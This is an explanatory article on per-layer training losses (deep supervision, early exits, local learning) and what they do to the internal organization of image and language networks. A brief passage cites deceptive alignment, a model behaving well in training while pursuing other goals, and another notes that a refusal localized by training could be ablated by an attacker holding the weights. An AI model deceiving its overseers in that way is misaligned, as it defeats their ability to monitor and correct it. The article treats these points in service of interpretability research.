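# How training losses on intermediate layers change the inside of deep networks

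## What per-layer losses are and what they might change

A deep neural network turns an input into a prediction by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the prediction is. Networks are usually trained end-to-end, with one loss at the output, which leaves open what the middle layers should compute. A per-layer loss is computed from the output of an intermediate layer and is usually added to the loss at the final layer. Training then also pushes the network to make good predictions from that intermediate layer.

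Per-layer losses became known in 2014, when researchers used them to make deep image classifiers easier to train. Some researchers now use them to change how a network organizes its internal computation. They hope people can then read that computation, separate it into parts, and find the parts that matter for safety. There is much less evidence for this second use.

### Layers, the residual stream and gradients

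Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. If h_l is the vector after layer l, and F_l is the calculation inside that layer, then

h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(h_(l−1))

The running sum is the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and adds its output to. Since the layers only add to the stream, layer 6 can still use whatever layer 1 wrote, unless a layer in between cancels it. So layer 6 does not depend on layer 5 alone, and two layers can easily end up doing the same job with the same information.

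Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head might bring information to a pronoun from the name it refers to. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The models in Kerce (2026), *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, are small, with six layers, six attention heads per layer, and vectors of 384 numbers.

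A readout is the small module that turns a layer's output into a prediction. In a language model, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. An ordinary model has one readout, after the last layer. But the stream has the same width at every depth, so engineers can attach a new readout after any layer or reuse the final one there. The layers, excluding the readouts, are called the trunk.

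The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. Each training step uses these gradients to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training computes the gradients backwards from the loss, layer by layer, so a loss at layer 3 yields gradients for layers 1 to 3 but none for layer 4, which had no part in producing layer 3's prediction.

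### The general loss, and how far each gradient travels

For a network of N layers, the usual form of the combined loss is

L = L_final + λ Σ w_l L_l,  with l running from 1 to N − 1

L_final is the loss at the output, and L_l is the loss of the prediction made from layer l. The weights w_l set the relative importance of the intermediate layers, and λ scales all of them together. Setting λ to zero gives end-to-end training. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, write the loss in this form, with cross-entropy (a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct token falls) at every layer. Intermediate layers can also be trained to predict something other than the final answer. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) trained layers at different depths to predict different concepts on the way to the main task.

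Kerce's settings use six layers and a λ of 0.1, with weights on the first five layers rising from 1/6 to 5/6. These weights sum to 2.5. Multiplied by λ, they give the intermediate losses a combined weight of 0.25, compared with 1 for the final loss. This is low by the standards of image models. *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) used two intermediate losses weighted at 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. A recent image-segmentation system, in *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025), used weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875.

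How much of this weight reaches a given layer depends on how far the gradients travel. In deep supervision, each loss's gradient flows back through all earlier layers. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of a single intermediate loss at layer K, where layers 1 to K receive the sum of two gradients and the layers above K receive only the gradient of the final loss. In local learning, each layer or block has its own loss, and a barrier stops gradients from later layers. The table applies both rules to the six-layer case, with each layer as its own block under local learning.

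| Layer | Weight on its own loss | Total intermediate weight reaching it, deep supervision | Total intermediate weight reaching it, local learning | Does the final loss reach it under local learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.250 | 0.017 | no |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.233 | 0.033 | no |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.050 | no |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.150 | 0.067 | no |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | no |
| 6 | 1 (final loss) | 0 | 0 | yes |

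Under deep supervision, the first layer's own loss has the smallest weight, but the total weight of the intermediate losses reaching that layer is the largest, because every later loss also sends a gradient through it. The final loss still reaches every layer with weight 1. These totals only add up the coefficients of the losses. The gradients can shrink, grow or oppose each other on the way down, so the real influence of a loss has to be measured. Under local learning, layer 1 receives no signal about what layers 2 to 6 will need, so it may discard information they could have used.

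Early exits do not fit neatly on this scale because they are defined by their use after training. An early exit is an intermediate readout from which the network can produce its output without running the remaining layers. Engineers can train the exits jointly with the trunk, with gradients flowing as in deep supervision, or they can freeze the trunk and train only the readouts. Freezing the trunk leaves the network's internal structure unchanged because no gradient gets past the readout. Whether adding exits changes the inside of a network therefore depends on which method the engineers use.

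### From easier optimization to internal structure

In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) attached a "companion" classifier to every hidden layer of an image network. They wanted to make the role of the intermediate layers more transparent, make early features better at telling classes apart, and counter exploding and vanishing gradients. A gradient vanishes when many layers shrink it in turn, leaving the early layers with almost no signal. Each companion loss dropped to zero once its classifier was good enough, and the researchers could also fade out all the companion losses during training.

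*Going deeper with convolutions* appeared in the same month and introduced GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier with two auxiliary classifiers attached to its middle layers. Its designers reasoned that much shallower networks already classified images well, so the middle layers of a deep one should hold useful features, and a loss there would strengthen the gradient reaching earlier layers. They discarded the auxiliary classifiers after training. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) applied the same reasoning more selectively. In an eight-layer model, the gradients tended to vanish at the fourth convolutional layer, so the extra loss was added right after that layer.

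*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which describes a successor to GoogLeNet, soon cast doubt on the optimization explanation. It compared training with and without the auxiliary classifier and found the two curves nearly identical until both networks had reached high accuracy. The network with the extra loss pulled slightly ahead only near the end. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two classifiers did no harm. The paper concluded that the auxiliary classifier works as a regularizer, meaning that it improves performance on new data by restraining the fit to the training data. Lee and colleagues had reported faster convergence, particularly with little training data, but they used different networks, so both findings may be right. Still, GoogLeNet's designers were probably wrong about why their intermediate loss helped, which is a reason to be cautious about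 later claims.

*The Shallow End*, an early paper by Guo, Tan and colleagues (2016), argued that intermediate layers in very deep networks become redundant because they receive too little supervision. Their 44-layer network with auxiliary losses beat a standard 110-layer one on three image benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence of redundancy, because a shorter network can do better for many reasons, and comparing accuracies doesn't establish which layers, if any, were duplicating each other.

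Concern about the safety of language models has drawn attention to their internal structure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a widening gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They argue that safety measures which look only at behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing something else. Looking inside a model would help if its parts were organized so that a person could tell which part does what. Kerce argues that standard transformers are not organized this way, because researchers identify an attention head as important for some behaviour, remove it, and see almost no change.

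Kerce trained two small transformers that differed only in whether they had per-layer losses, and found that removing chosen heads had 5 to 23 times more effect in the one that did. Both models had an unusual architecture and were trained on grade-school teaching texts, and some of the effects compared in these ratios were tiny. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) also provides evidence that the loss affects the internal computation. It trained five pairs of looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, to follow eight steps through a graph. The models in each pair had the same initial weights, inputs, architecture and number of updates, but one had a loss only after the last loop, while the other was supervised at each step. Their intermediate predictions differed, and so did the results of intervening on their internal states with the same method.

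### Four properties that people run together

People often describe the hoped-for change as greater "modularity". Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no agreed definition of the word. Different fields use it to mean limited dependence between parts, specialized functions, or interchangeable parts, among other things. Four narrower terms are easier to test.

Linear decodability is how accurately a linear readout can recover a given quantity from a layer's output. A linear readout only takes weighted sums of the numbers in that output, so it can do little computing of its own. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained such readouts on every layer and blocked their gradients from reaching the network, so that measuring the network did not change it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained end to end on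 a thousand classes, the readouts' error fell at almost every step, from 94 per cent after the first residual block to 31 per cent after the sixteenth, though no loss had trained the middle layers to be decodable. Because decodability rises with depth anyway, a network with per-layer losses needs to be compared with one that lacks them to see what the losses change.

Decodability concerns the form of information more than its amount. A layer cannot contain more information about the right answer than the layer before it, because that earlier layer is its only input. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of a picture file. The bytes hold more information, but a person in danger can use only the picture. They also found that the untrained, random layers of a small digit classifier cut the readout's error from 8 to 2 per cent. So a quantity can become easier to read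 without the network having learned to compute it. Barez and colleagues also urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information.

A component is redundant to the degree that a network can lose it without performing worse because other components do the same work. Researchers test for redundancy by ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output to see what changes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaces an attention head's signal with its average, so that the head still adds a constant to the residual stream but nothing that depends on the input. Evidence that layers are redundant is not evidence that attention heads are, or vice versa. A small ablation effect also does not establish redundancy by itself. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found very small effects from removing heads that seemed to help a 410-million-parameter model interpret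 ambiguous words, and suggested that the heads' functions overlap. That is a reasonable reading, but removing heads that contribute nothing to the task would give the same result. Later components may also compensate for the removal within the same pass through the network, which is called self-repair.

Specialization is the degree to which different components serve different functions. Kerce and Fox scored heads by how much their attention patterns differed, and the score rose from 0.42 with four heads per layer to 0.85 with sixteen. This score can count redundant heads as specialized, because two heads could attend to different words and still write the same information into the residual stream.

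A computation is localizable if a known, small part of the network carries it out, and removing that part stops the computation but affects little else. This is a stricter requirement than having a circuit, which usually means a sparse set of components responsible for some behaviour. A circuit can run through every layer, and its components can also contribute to other behaviours.

### A three-layer network in which the properties come apart

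Suppose a network has three layers and a stream of seven slots. Four slots hold the inputs a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1, with all sixteen combinations equally common. The other slots, u, v and w, start at zero. The network must compute whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ. A linear readout of the raw inputs can be right for at most three of the four combinations of a and b, so at least one layer must compute a nonlinear function of the inputs.

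Layer 1 writes 1 into u if a and b differ. Layer 2 computes the same result from a and b, without using u, and writes it into v. Layer 3 writes 1 into w if c and d differ. The final readout is yes for the first question if u + v is above 3/4, and yes for the second if w is above 3/4. Ablating a layer means setting its output to zero.

| Layers ablated | Correct on a and b | Correct on c and d |
|---|---|---|
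| none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 and 2 together | 50% | 100% |

Whether a and b differ is perfectly decodable from the output of every layer. Layers 1 and 2 both compute it, so removing any one layer leaves the answer intact, and only ablating the two together reveals this redundancy. Other methods would mislead here, since a linear readout alone could suggest that the fact is computed only at layer 1, and ablating one layer at a time would suggest that no layer computes it. In the same network, the fact about c and d is decodable only at the end, computed once, and localizable to layer 3. A single modularity score for the network would average over these two cases and describe neither accurately.

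If layer 2 instead writes nothing, the stream still carries u upwards, so the first fact is exactly as decodable at every layer as before, but ablating layer 1 now reduces the answer to a 50-50 guess. Both networks equally satisfy per-layer losses that measure only whether each layer's output yields the right answer. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that once some layer meets its target, the layers above can meet theirs by passing its output along unchanged. Cross-entropy may be slightly lower with the duplicate, because a readout of fixed size gives a more confident prediction when u + v is 2 than when it is 1.

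Kerce argues that per-layer losses should reduce redundancy because, under a single final loss, layers can leave errors for later layers to correct and build up backup pathways, whereas a loss at every depth makes each layer contribute something distinct. That may well describe the networks that training tends to produce, but it does not follow from the loss, since the network with two copies minimizes it just as well. Any reduction in redundancy therefore has to be shown by ablation each time.

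Different tests of a component's role can also disagree in real models. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, examined three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and picked out heads that passed three common checks: the behaviour depended on them, they encoded it linearly, and restoring them after ablation restored the behaviour. Copying these heads' activity into a different prompt routinely failed to transfer the computation.

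### What to choose, what to measure, and what would count as success

Training with per-layer losses means choosing which layers get a loss, what those layers should predict, how much weight each loss gets, and how far back its gradient propagates. The right choices depend on the purpose. An early exit meant to make a model faster only needs to be accurate, so it doesn't matter if later layers repeat its computation. If people need to inspect the model at each depth, being able to decode each layer's representation matters most.

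The hardest purpose to achieve is confining a safety-relevant computation, meaning the internal work behind a behaviour or capability that overseers want to monitor or remove, such as refusing a request or using dangerous knowledge. Decodability is not enough here, because overseers would also have to know in advance which part to remove. Removing it would have to stop the behaviour while leaving other abilities largely intact, and the effect would have to be clearly stronger than in a control network trained identically but without the extra losses. The computation should also not reappear through another part of the network when someone tries to elicit it. Even successful confinement may have drawbacks. Kerce points out that the tangled, redundant routing of ordinary networks may be part of what makes them robust, and if one ablation can switch off a refusal, an attacker who has the weights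 can easily do the same.

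## Adding exits to a shared trunk

Engineers who add intermediate readouts to a network must first decide whether the readouts' losses may change the trunk. They can train the trunk alone, then freeze it and fit the readouts, which *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) calls disjoint training. In joint training, the trunk and all the readouts train together from the start. In mixed training, the trunk trains alone first, then together with the readouts.

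### Three regimes and their objectives

Let θ stand for the weights of the trunk, φ_k for those of readout k, and L_k for the loss of that readout's prediction. Readout K is the last one, and the coefficient α_k sets how much L_k counts.

| Regime | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | minimize L_K over θ and φ_K | hold θ fixed and minimize Σ α_k L_k over the readouts |
| Joint | minimize Σ α_k L_k over θ and all the readouts | none |
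| Mixed | minimize L_K over θ and φ_K | minimize Σ α_k L_k over θ and all the readouts, starting from the θ already found |

Disjoint training freezes the trunk in its second stage, so the exits' losses share no trainable weights. Each exit therefore trains independently, and the loss coefficients don't affect the best solution. The network's final predictions also stay the same. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) froze the trunk to stop exits interfering with one another and to keep the original features stable. Freezing also turns the exits into probes like those of Alain and Bengio, so their accuracy measures what end-to-end training happened to make decodable.

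Joint and mixed training minimize the same sum over the same weights, so they have the same best solutions. They differ only in their starting weights, but this can matter a great deal because a deep network has many good solutions, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

### Early classifiers that harmed later ones

In the first careful study of joint training, *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) attached one intermediate classifier to a ResNet, a standard image network with a residual stream, and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. They tried six positions, using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The extra classifier reduced the final one's accuracy by up to 7 per cent, with larger drops at earlier positions. They attributed this to the early layers learning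 features immediately useful to the nearby classifier and discarding information that later layers needed.

A DenseNet was affected much less. Each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side, so if one layer discards information, later layers can still get it from the layers before that one. Huang and colleagues used the same connections in their network, MSDNet, which also keeps coarse and fine versions of the image at every depth.

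Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, disputed the idea that accurate internal classifiers must cost final accuracy. They attached six to each of four ordinary image networks, at points between 15 and 90 per cent of the network's total computation. Each loss started with a weight of 0.01, which rose steadily to the share of computation used up to that point. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, the best internal classifier then beat the original network in all four cases, by margins from 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. On frozen trunks, only one of the four did. Kaya and colleagues reported that joint training often improved the original accuracy too. But they had changed the weights, the schedule, the number of classifiers and the dataset all at once, so their result doesn't reveal which change removed the harm. (The developers of a recent language model, in *Ruyi2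 Technical Report* (2026), did the reverse and let the exits' weights shrink during training.)

Kaya and colleagues are better known for describing "overthinking", which happens when a network can reach the right answer before its final layer. The remaining layers then waste computation and sometimes change the right answer to a wrong one. This is a different problem from exits harming each other in training, and it also occurs on frozen trunks.

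Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) later pointed out in *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* that deep classifiers can also hold back early ones. Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026), in *ADC-RANet*, measured this in RANet, an image classifier with eight exits that starts with a low-resolution picture and moves to higher resolutions if needed. The network scored 68.3 per cent at the first exit and 70.7 at the second when trained with only its low-resolution exits. Training with all the exits lowered these scores to 67.5 and 69.7. Joint training can therefore harm both early and late exits, and the amount of harm depends on the architecture and the weights.

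### Gradients that partly conflict

Exits share weights, so a weight update that reduces one exit's loss can increase another's. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles, and −1 for opposites. According to *Recon* (2023), subtracting s times a gradient g from the weights, for small s, changes loss i by about −s (g_i · g), where g_i is the gradient of loss i and · is the dot product.

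Suppose an early exit and the final readout share two weights. The early exit's gradient is (4, 1) and the final loss's gradient is (−1, 1). Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces the early exit's loss and raises the final one. The dot product is −4 + 1 = −3 and the cosine is −0.51, so the gradients conflict, though only over one of the two weights. With s = 0.01, the available steps have these effects:

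| Losses used for the step | Combined gradient | Change in the early exit's loss | Change in the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| final loss only | (−1, 1) | +0.030 | −0.020 |
| both, equally weighted | (3, 2) | −0.140 | +0.010 |
| both, early exit weighted at 1/4 | (0, 1.25) | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| both, after projection | (2.21, 3.68) | −0.125 | −0.015 |

With equal weights, the final loss rises even though its gradient is part of the sum, because the early exit's gradient is about three times as long. The final loss would fall with any weight below 2/3 on the early exit. The last row uses the method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other before adding them. This problem does not arise in disjoint training.

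Kubaty and colleagues define the gradient dominance of an exit as the cosine between its gradient and the total gradient. In the equally weighted case above, the early exit scores 0.94 and the final readout −0.20. The measure ignores length, so an exit with a gradient of (0.003, 0.002) would score 1 here while contributing almost nothing to the total. In a whole network, a shallow exit also has no gradient in the layers above it, which by itself lowers the exit's score if the cosine covers every layer.

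In RANet, Severino de Araujo and colleagues compared gradients only on the weights that two exits share. The cosine between the first exit's gradient and the others' fell from 0.24 for the second exit to 0.09 for the eighth, and it was negative in 6 to 27 per cent of training batches. The gradients therefore pointed in nearly unrelated directions most of the time and conflicted in a minority of batches. The first exit's gradient had a length of 1.99, against 0.16 for the last. This makes it hard to accept as a general rule the suggestion in *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) that deeper exits may dominate the shared updates and leave shallow ones under-trained.

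Changing the weights on the losses moved the conflict to other exits without removing it. Training each exit to match the next one's predicted probabilities, as well as the correct labels, worked better. The gradient cosine with the second exit rose to 0.43, and no pair of gradients conflicted in more than 7 per cent of batches. The first exit's accuracy rose from 67.4 to 70.3 per cent, while the last exit's rose by only half a point.

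A more drastic remedy is to divide up the features. *Deep Feature Surgery* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits each layer's output so that one half learns only from that layer's exit and the other half only from later losses, though all the exits can use both. On MSDNet, the paper reported 79.56 per cent accuracy at the last exit, compared with 73.89 for ordinary joint training. The second figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. When Severino de Araujo and colleagues adapted the method to RANet, the first two exits improved and all six later ones got worse.

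Gradients alone are not enough to judge a training method. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that gradient conflict did not correlate well with networks' performance on several tasks. *MetaPOCS* (2026), which studied networks that fill gaps in seismic data, likewise found that better-balanced gradients did not imply better output from the exits. The formula behind the table describes one small training step, but a network takes many thousands of steps, and the gradients change at each one.

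### What the choice of regime does to accuracy

Kubaty and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the three regimes. They used ResNets, MSDNet and vision transformers (which process patches of an image as tokens) for images, and BERT, an older language model, for text. They averaged each result over three random seeds. They trained each network until no exit had improved for a set number of passes through the data, so that slower training would not put a regime at a disadvantage. At test time, the network used the answer from the first exit whose confidence reached a threshold, which the researchers adjusted to meet a limit on average computation.

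These accuracies are for ViT-T, a small 12-layer vision transformer, on ImageNet's thousand classes. The budgets are percentages of the compute needed to run the whole trunk.

| Regime | 25% budget | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10.22 | 35.15 | 61.23 | 71.61 |
| Joint | 36.39 | 61.89 | 68.08 | 68.39 |
| Mixed | 35.91 | 62.96 | 70.79 | 71.20 |

Joint training lowered full-budget accuracy by 3.2 points, several times the variation between seeds, but more than tripled accuracy at a quarter of the budget. Mixed training kept nearly all of that gain and lowered full-budget accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between seeds. So most of the drop in accuracy from joint training on this network came from the starting point, and the trunk could support useful exits with little drop in full-budget accuracy.

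Joint training lowered accuracy in only some networks. On CIFAR-100, it beat disjoint training at full budget in all three networks trained from scratch, by 0.4 points for a ResNet, 2.5 for a ViT-T and 5.5 for MSDNet. MSDNet did better with joint training at every budget, which fits its original purpose. The two ImageNet networks lost accuracy with joint training, and a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet lost a little, within the variation between seeds. The extra losses may act as a regularizer, as *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* suggested, and so help more when there is less data. But the architectures also differ, and the comparison wasn't designed to test this explanation.

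A trunk that is already well trained can lose more accuracy when the exits are trained together with it. Kubaty and colleagues fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet, for CIFAR-100. At full budget, the disjoint version reached 89.95 per cent accuracy, the joint one 87.85 and the mixed one 88.23. But at 35 per cent of the budget, the disjoint version reached only 28.50 per cent, against about 73 for the other two.

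Extra training time does not explain the advantage of the mixed regime over the joint one. On ResNet-50, mixed training took an average of 1,166 passes through the data, compared with 1,610 for joint training and 523 for disjoint training.

Engineers can also add exits one at a time, but the order matters. In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks*, Zniber, Karrakchou and Ghogho (2026) found that each new exit can degrade those already trained. They countered this by protecting either the weights that earlier exits rely on or the predictions those exits make. Kubaty and colleagues tried several sequential schemes on a ViT-T with CIFAR-100. One trained the exits from shallowest to deepest, each time unfreezing only the current exit's part of the trunk. It reached 34.5 per cent accuracy at full budget, about half that of joint training. Another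 started with a trained trunk and added exits from deepest to shallowest, much as LayerSkip does for language models. It reached 71.6 per cent, slightly better than ordinary mixed training.

### What the regimes change inside the trunk

Kubaty and colleagues varied the size of the readouts on a ViT-T trained on Tiny ImageNet. With single-layer readouts and a quarter of the budget, accuracy was 26 per cent for disjoint training, 42 for joint and 44 for mixed. Larger two-layer readouts raised the disjoint figure to 34 but barely changed the mixed one, and at higher budgets they made the mixed network slightly worse. A bigger readout can probably do some of the computing that a frozen trunk has left undone, while a trunk trained with exits has already put the information into an easily readable form. These results are good evidence that per-layer losses make early layers more decodable, but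 they don't show how the trunk divides its work.

Kubaty and colleagues also found that, in ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, exits in the middle of the network had the highest gradient dominance under joint training, while the deepest exits had the highest under mixed training. Under mixed training, the early layers were therefore still learning mainly in the direction set by later losses, as they would in a network without exits.

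Mode connectivity tests whether two trained networks are versions of the same solution. The researchers first reorder the units of one network to match those of the other, since the numbering of units is arbitrary. They then measure the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. If the loss stays low, the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the disjoint and mixed networks shared a basin, and the joint network lay in a different one.

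This supports the idea that joint training finds a different kind of solution, but less strongly than it seems to. Mixed training starts from a trunk trained in the same way as the disjoint one, so its weights have less far to move. Two networks trained under the same regime from different random starts can also end up in different basins, so the comparison needs such pairs as a baseline. Even a real barrier wouldn't show whether the two networks organize their computation differently or do the same computation with different weights.

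Kubaty and colleagues measured numerical rank, which counts the independent directions in a layer's output. They put the outputs for many inputs into a matrix, with one row per input and one column per feature, and computed its rank. In a trunk trained alone, the rank was higher in early layers and lower in deep ones. It rose across the layers once exits could influence the trunk, and mixed training ended with ranks comparable to those from joint training. The researchers interpret the increase as greater expressiveness, meaning that the layers can represent more varied patterns.

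However, rank does not measure how specialized the units are. Any invertible mixing of the features leaves the rank unchanged, so a layer with one function per unit can have the same rank as a layer where every unit carries a blend of all the functions. Rank also does not detect redundancy. In the three-layer example of the previous section, the output of layer 2 has rank 5 whether layer 2 repeats layer 1's calculation or writes nothing.

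The last measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing a layer's output reduces uncertainty about the input. Compared with training the trunk alone, training the exits together with the trunk raised the estimates in early layers and lowered them in the final layers. Joint training shifted them more than mixed training did. Taken at face value, the higher estimates in early layers count against Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that early exits do harm by making nearby layers discard information.

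But mutual information is very hard to estimate in a network with no randomness. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved that, in networks built from strictly increasing functions such as tanh, mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs and a constant that doesn't depend on the weights for discrete ones. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this result to leaky ReLU and notes that plain ReLU behaves slightly differently but has other problems. Researchers have often avoided the problem by sorting each output into bins and measuring the information in the bin numbers.

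The width of the bins can then determine the estimate of mutual information, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains. Suppose eight equally likely inputs produce the outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each output identifies its input, so the mutual information is 3 bits. With bins of width 0.5, the estimate is 1 bit. If the layer halves all its outputs, they fall into a single bin and the estimate drops to zero, although the next layer could recover the original values by doubling them.

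Kubaty and colleagues made their estimates by random sampling and acknowledge that these do not always fall with depth. The true value, like information about the right answer, can never rise from one layer to the next, so any rise is an estimation error. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) argues that estimates in deterministic networks often describe geometry, such as how tightly the outputs cluster, in a way that depends on the estimator. The shift between early and late layers may therefore be a real change in how the trunk spreads out its representations, but it doesn't establish how much information each layer holds or where any particular computation happens.

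There is one mathematical result about what joint training does across depth. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, proved that in a jointly trained residual network, only a limited number of exits can have a training loss above any given level, however deep the network is. They assume that some infinitely deep network exists whose loss after block k is at most βρ^k, with ρ below 1. If γ is the weight on each intermediate loss and the trained network comes within δ of the lowest possible total loss, that total is at most

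J = γβ/(1 − ρ) + β + δ

Every exit with a loss above ε adds at least γε to the total, so there can be at most J/(γε) such exits. With β = 2, ρ = 0.5, γ = 1 and δ = 0, J is 6, and at most 60 exits can have a loss above 0.1. This limit is the same for networks of 100 and 1,000 blocks. Reducing γ to 0.1 raises it to 240 exits.

The limit is of no use for a six-layer model like Kerce's. For very deep networks, it implies that most of the exits must already fit the training data well, so engineers could cut off many of the later blocks and answer from an earlier exit with little increase in training loss. Kerce hoped that a loss at every depth would make each layer contribute something distinct, but in a deep enough network the same losses can leave many layers contributing almost nothing.

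## Training each layer on its own loss

Exits on a shared trunk can harm one another because their losses all change the same weights. Local learning avoids this by stopping the gradients between blocks of layers. Later losses then cannot correct an early block, so local learning best isolates what a per-layer loss does to the layers beneath it.

Most researchers who use local learning want to reduce the memory and time that training takes. In end-to-end training, a layer must keep its outputs in memory until the gradient has come back through every later layer, and it can't update its weights before then. A block with its own loss can update immediately and free the memory.

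### How the gradient stops

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, write the computation of block k as

h_k = F_k(sg[h_(k−1)])

where h_k is the block's output, F_k is the calculation inside it, and sg is the stop-gradient operation. Stop-gradient leaves the numbers unchanged on the way up, but training treats them as constants, so no gradient passes back through them. A training step runs as follows:

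1. Block k takes the output of block k − 1 and computes h_k.
2. An auxiliary network turns h_k into a prediction, and the local loss compares this with a target. (An auxiliary network is a readout that exists only for training. It can be a single linear layer or have several layers of its own.)
3. The gradient of the local loss flows back through the auxiliary network and block k, then stops.
4. Block k and its auxiliary network update their weights.

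The last block uses the model's real readout and the ordinary final loss. Engineers discard the auxiliary networks after training, so the finished model runs exactly like one trained end to end. They can train all the blocks at once, or train one block fully, freeze it and add the next.

### The usual local targets

The simplest local loss is the same cross-entropy that the final layer uses. Each block then tries to predict the right answer by itself.

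The supervised contrastive loss compares pairs of examples. For an image i and another image p of the same class, it is

−log [ exp(h_i · h_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(h_i · h_a / τ) ]

where a runs over all the other images in the batch, and a smaller τ makes the loss concentrate on the most similar ones. Minimizing it pulls images of one class together and pushes the rest away.

Similarity matching, from *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals* (2019), computes the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of images in a batch, after subtracting the mean, and does the same for the labels. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. With ten equally common classes, the target similarity is 1 for two images of the same class and −1/9 for two of different classes.

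The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, instead makes the label part of the input. As *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025) describes it, a positive example is an image with its correct label written into the first few numbers, and a negative example is an image with a wrong label. Each layer computes a "goodness" G, the sum of the squares of its outputs, and learns to make this high for positive examples and low for negative ones. For a positive example x⁺ and a negative one x⁻, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, give the loss as

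−log σ(G(x⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(x⁻))

where θ is a threshold and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness across its layers.

Each layer also scales its output to length 1 before passing it on. *HCL-FF* (2026) explains that otherwise the next layer could simply inherit the goodness. However, scaling can also erase the difference between a right and a wrong label. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) for an image with the right label and (0.3, 0.4) for the same image with a wrong one. The goodness is 25 for the right label and 0.25 for the wrong one, so the layer separates them very well. But scaling turns both outputs into (0.6, 0.8), so the next layer cannot distinguish them.

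### An early jump, then a plateau

In *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, Sakamoto and Sato (2024) compared end-to-end training with layer-wise training, the strictest form of local learning. Each block was a single layer or, in a ResNet, the smallest unit with one skip connection. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy, using the best auxiliary network for each layer-wise result.

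| Network | End-to-end, cross-entropy | Layer-wise, cross-entropy | End-to-end, contrastive | Layer-wise, contrastive | Layer-wise, similarity matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| ResNet18 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| ResNet50 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

With cross-entropy, the deeper ResNet50 beat VGG11 by 3.2 points under end-to-end training but by only 1.1 under layer-wise training, where the layers couldn't learn together. The gap between the two training methods was also larger on CIFAR-100, a harder task, where VGG11 scored 68.9 per cent end to end and 60.3 layer by layer.

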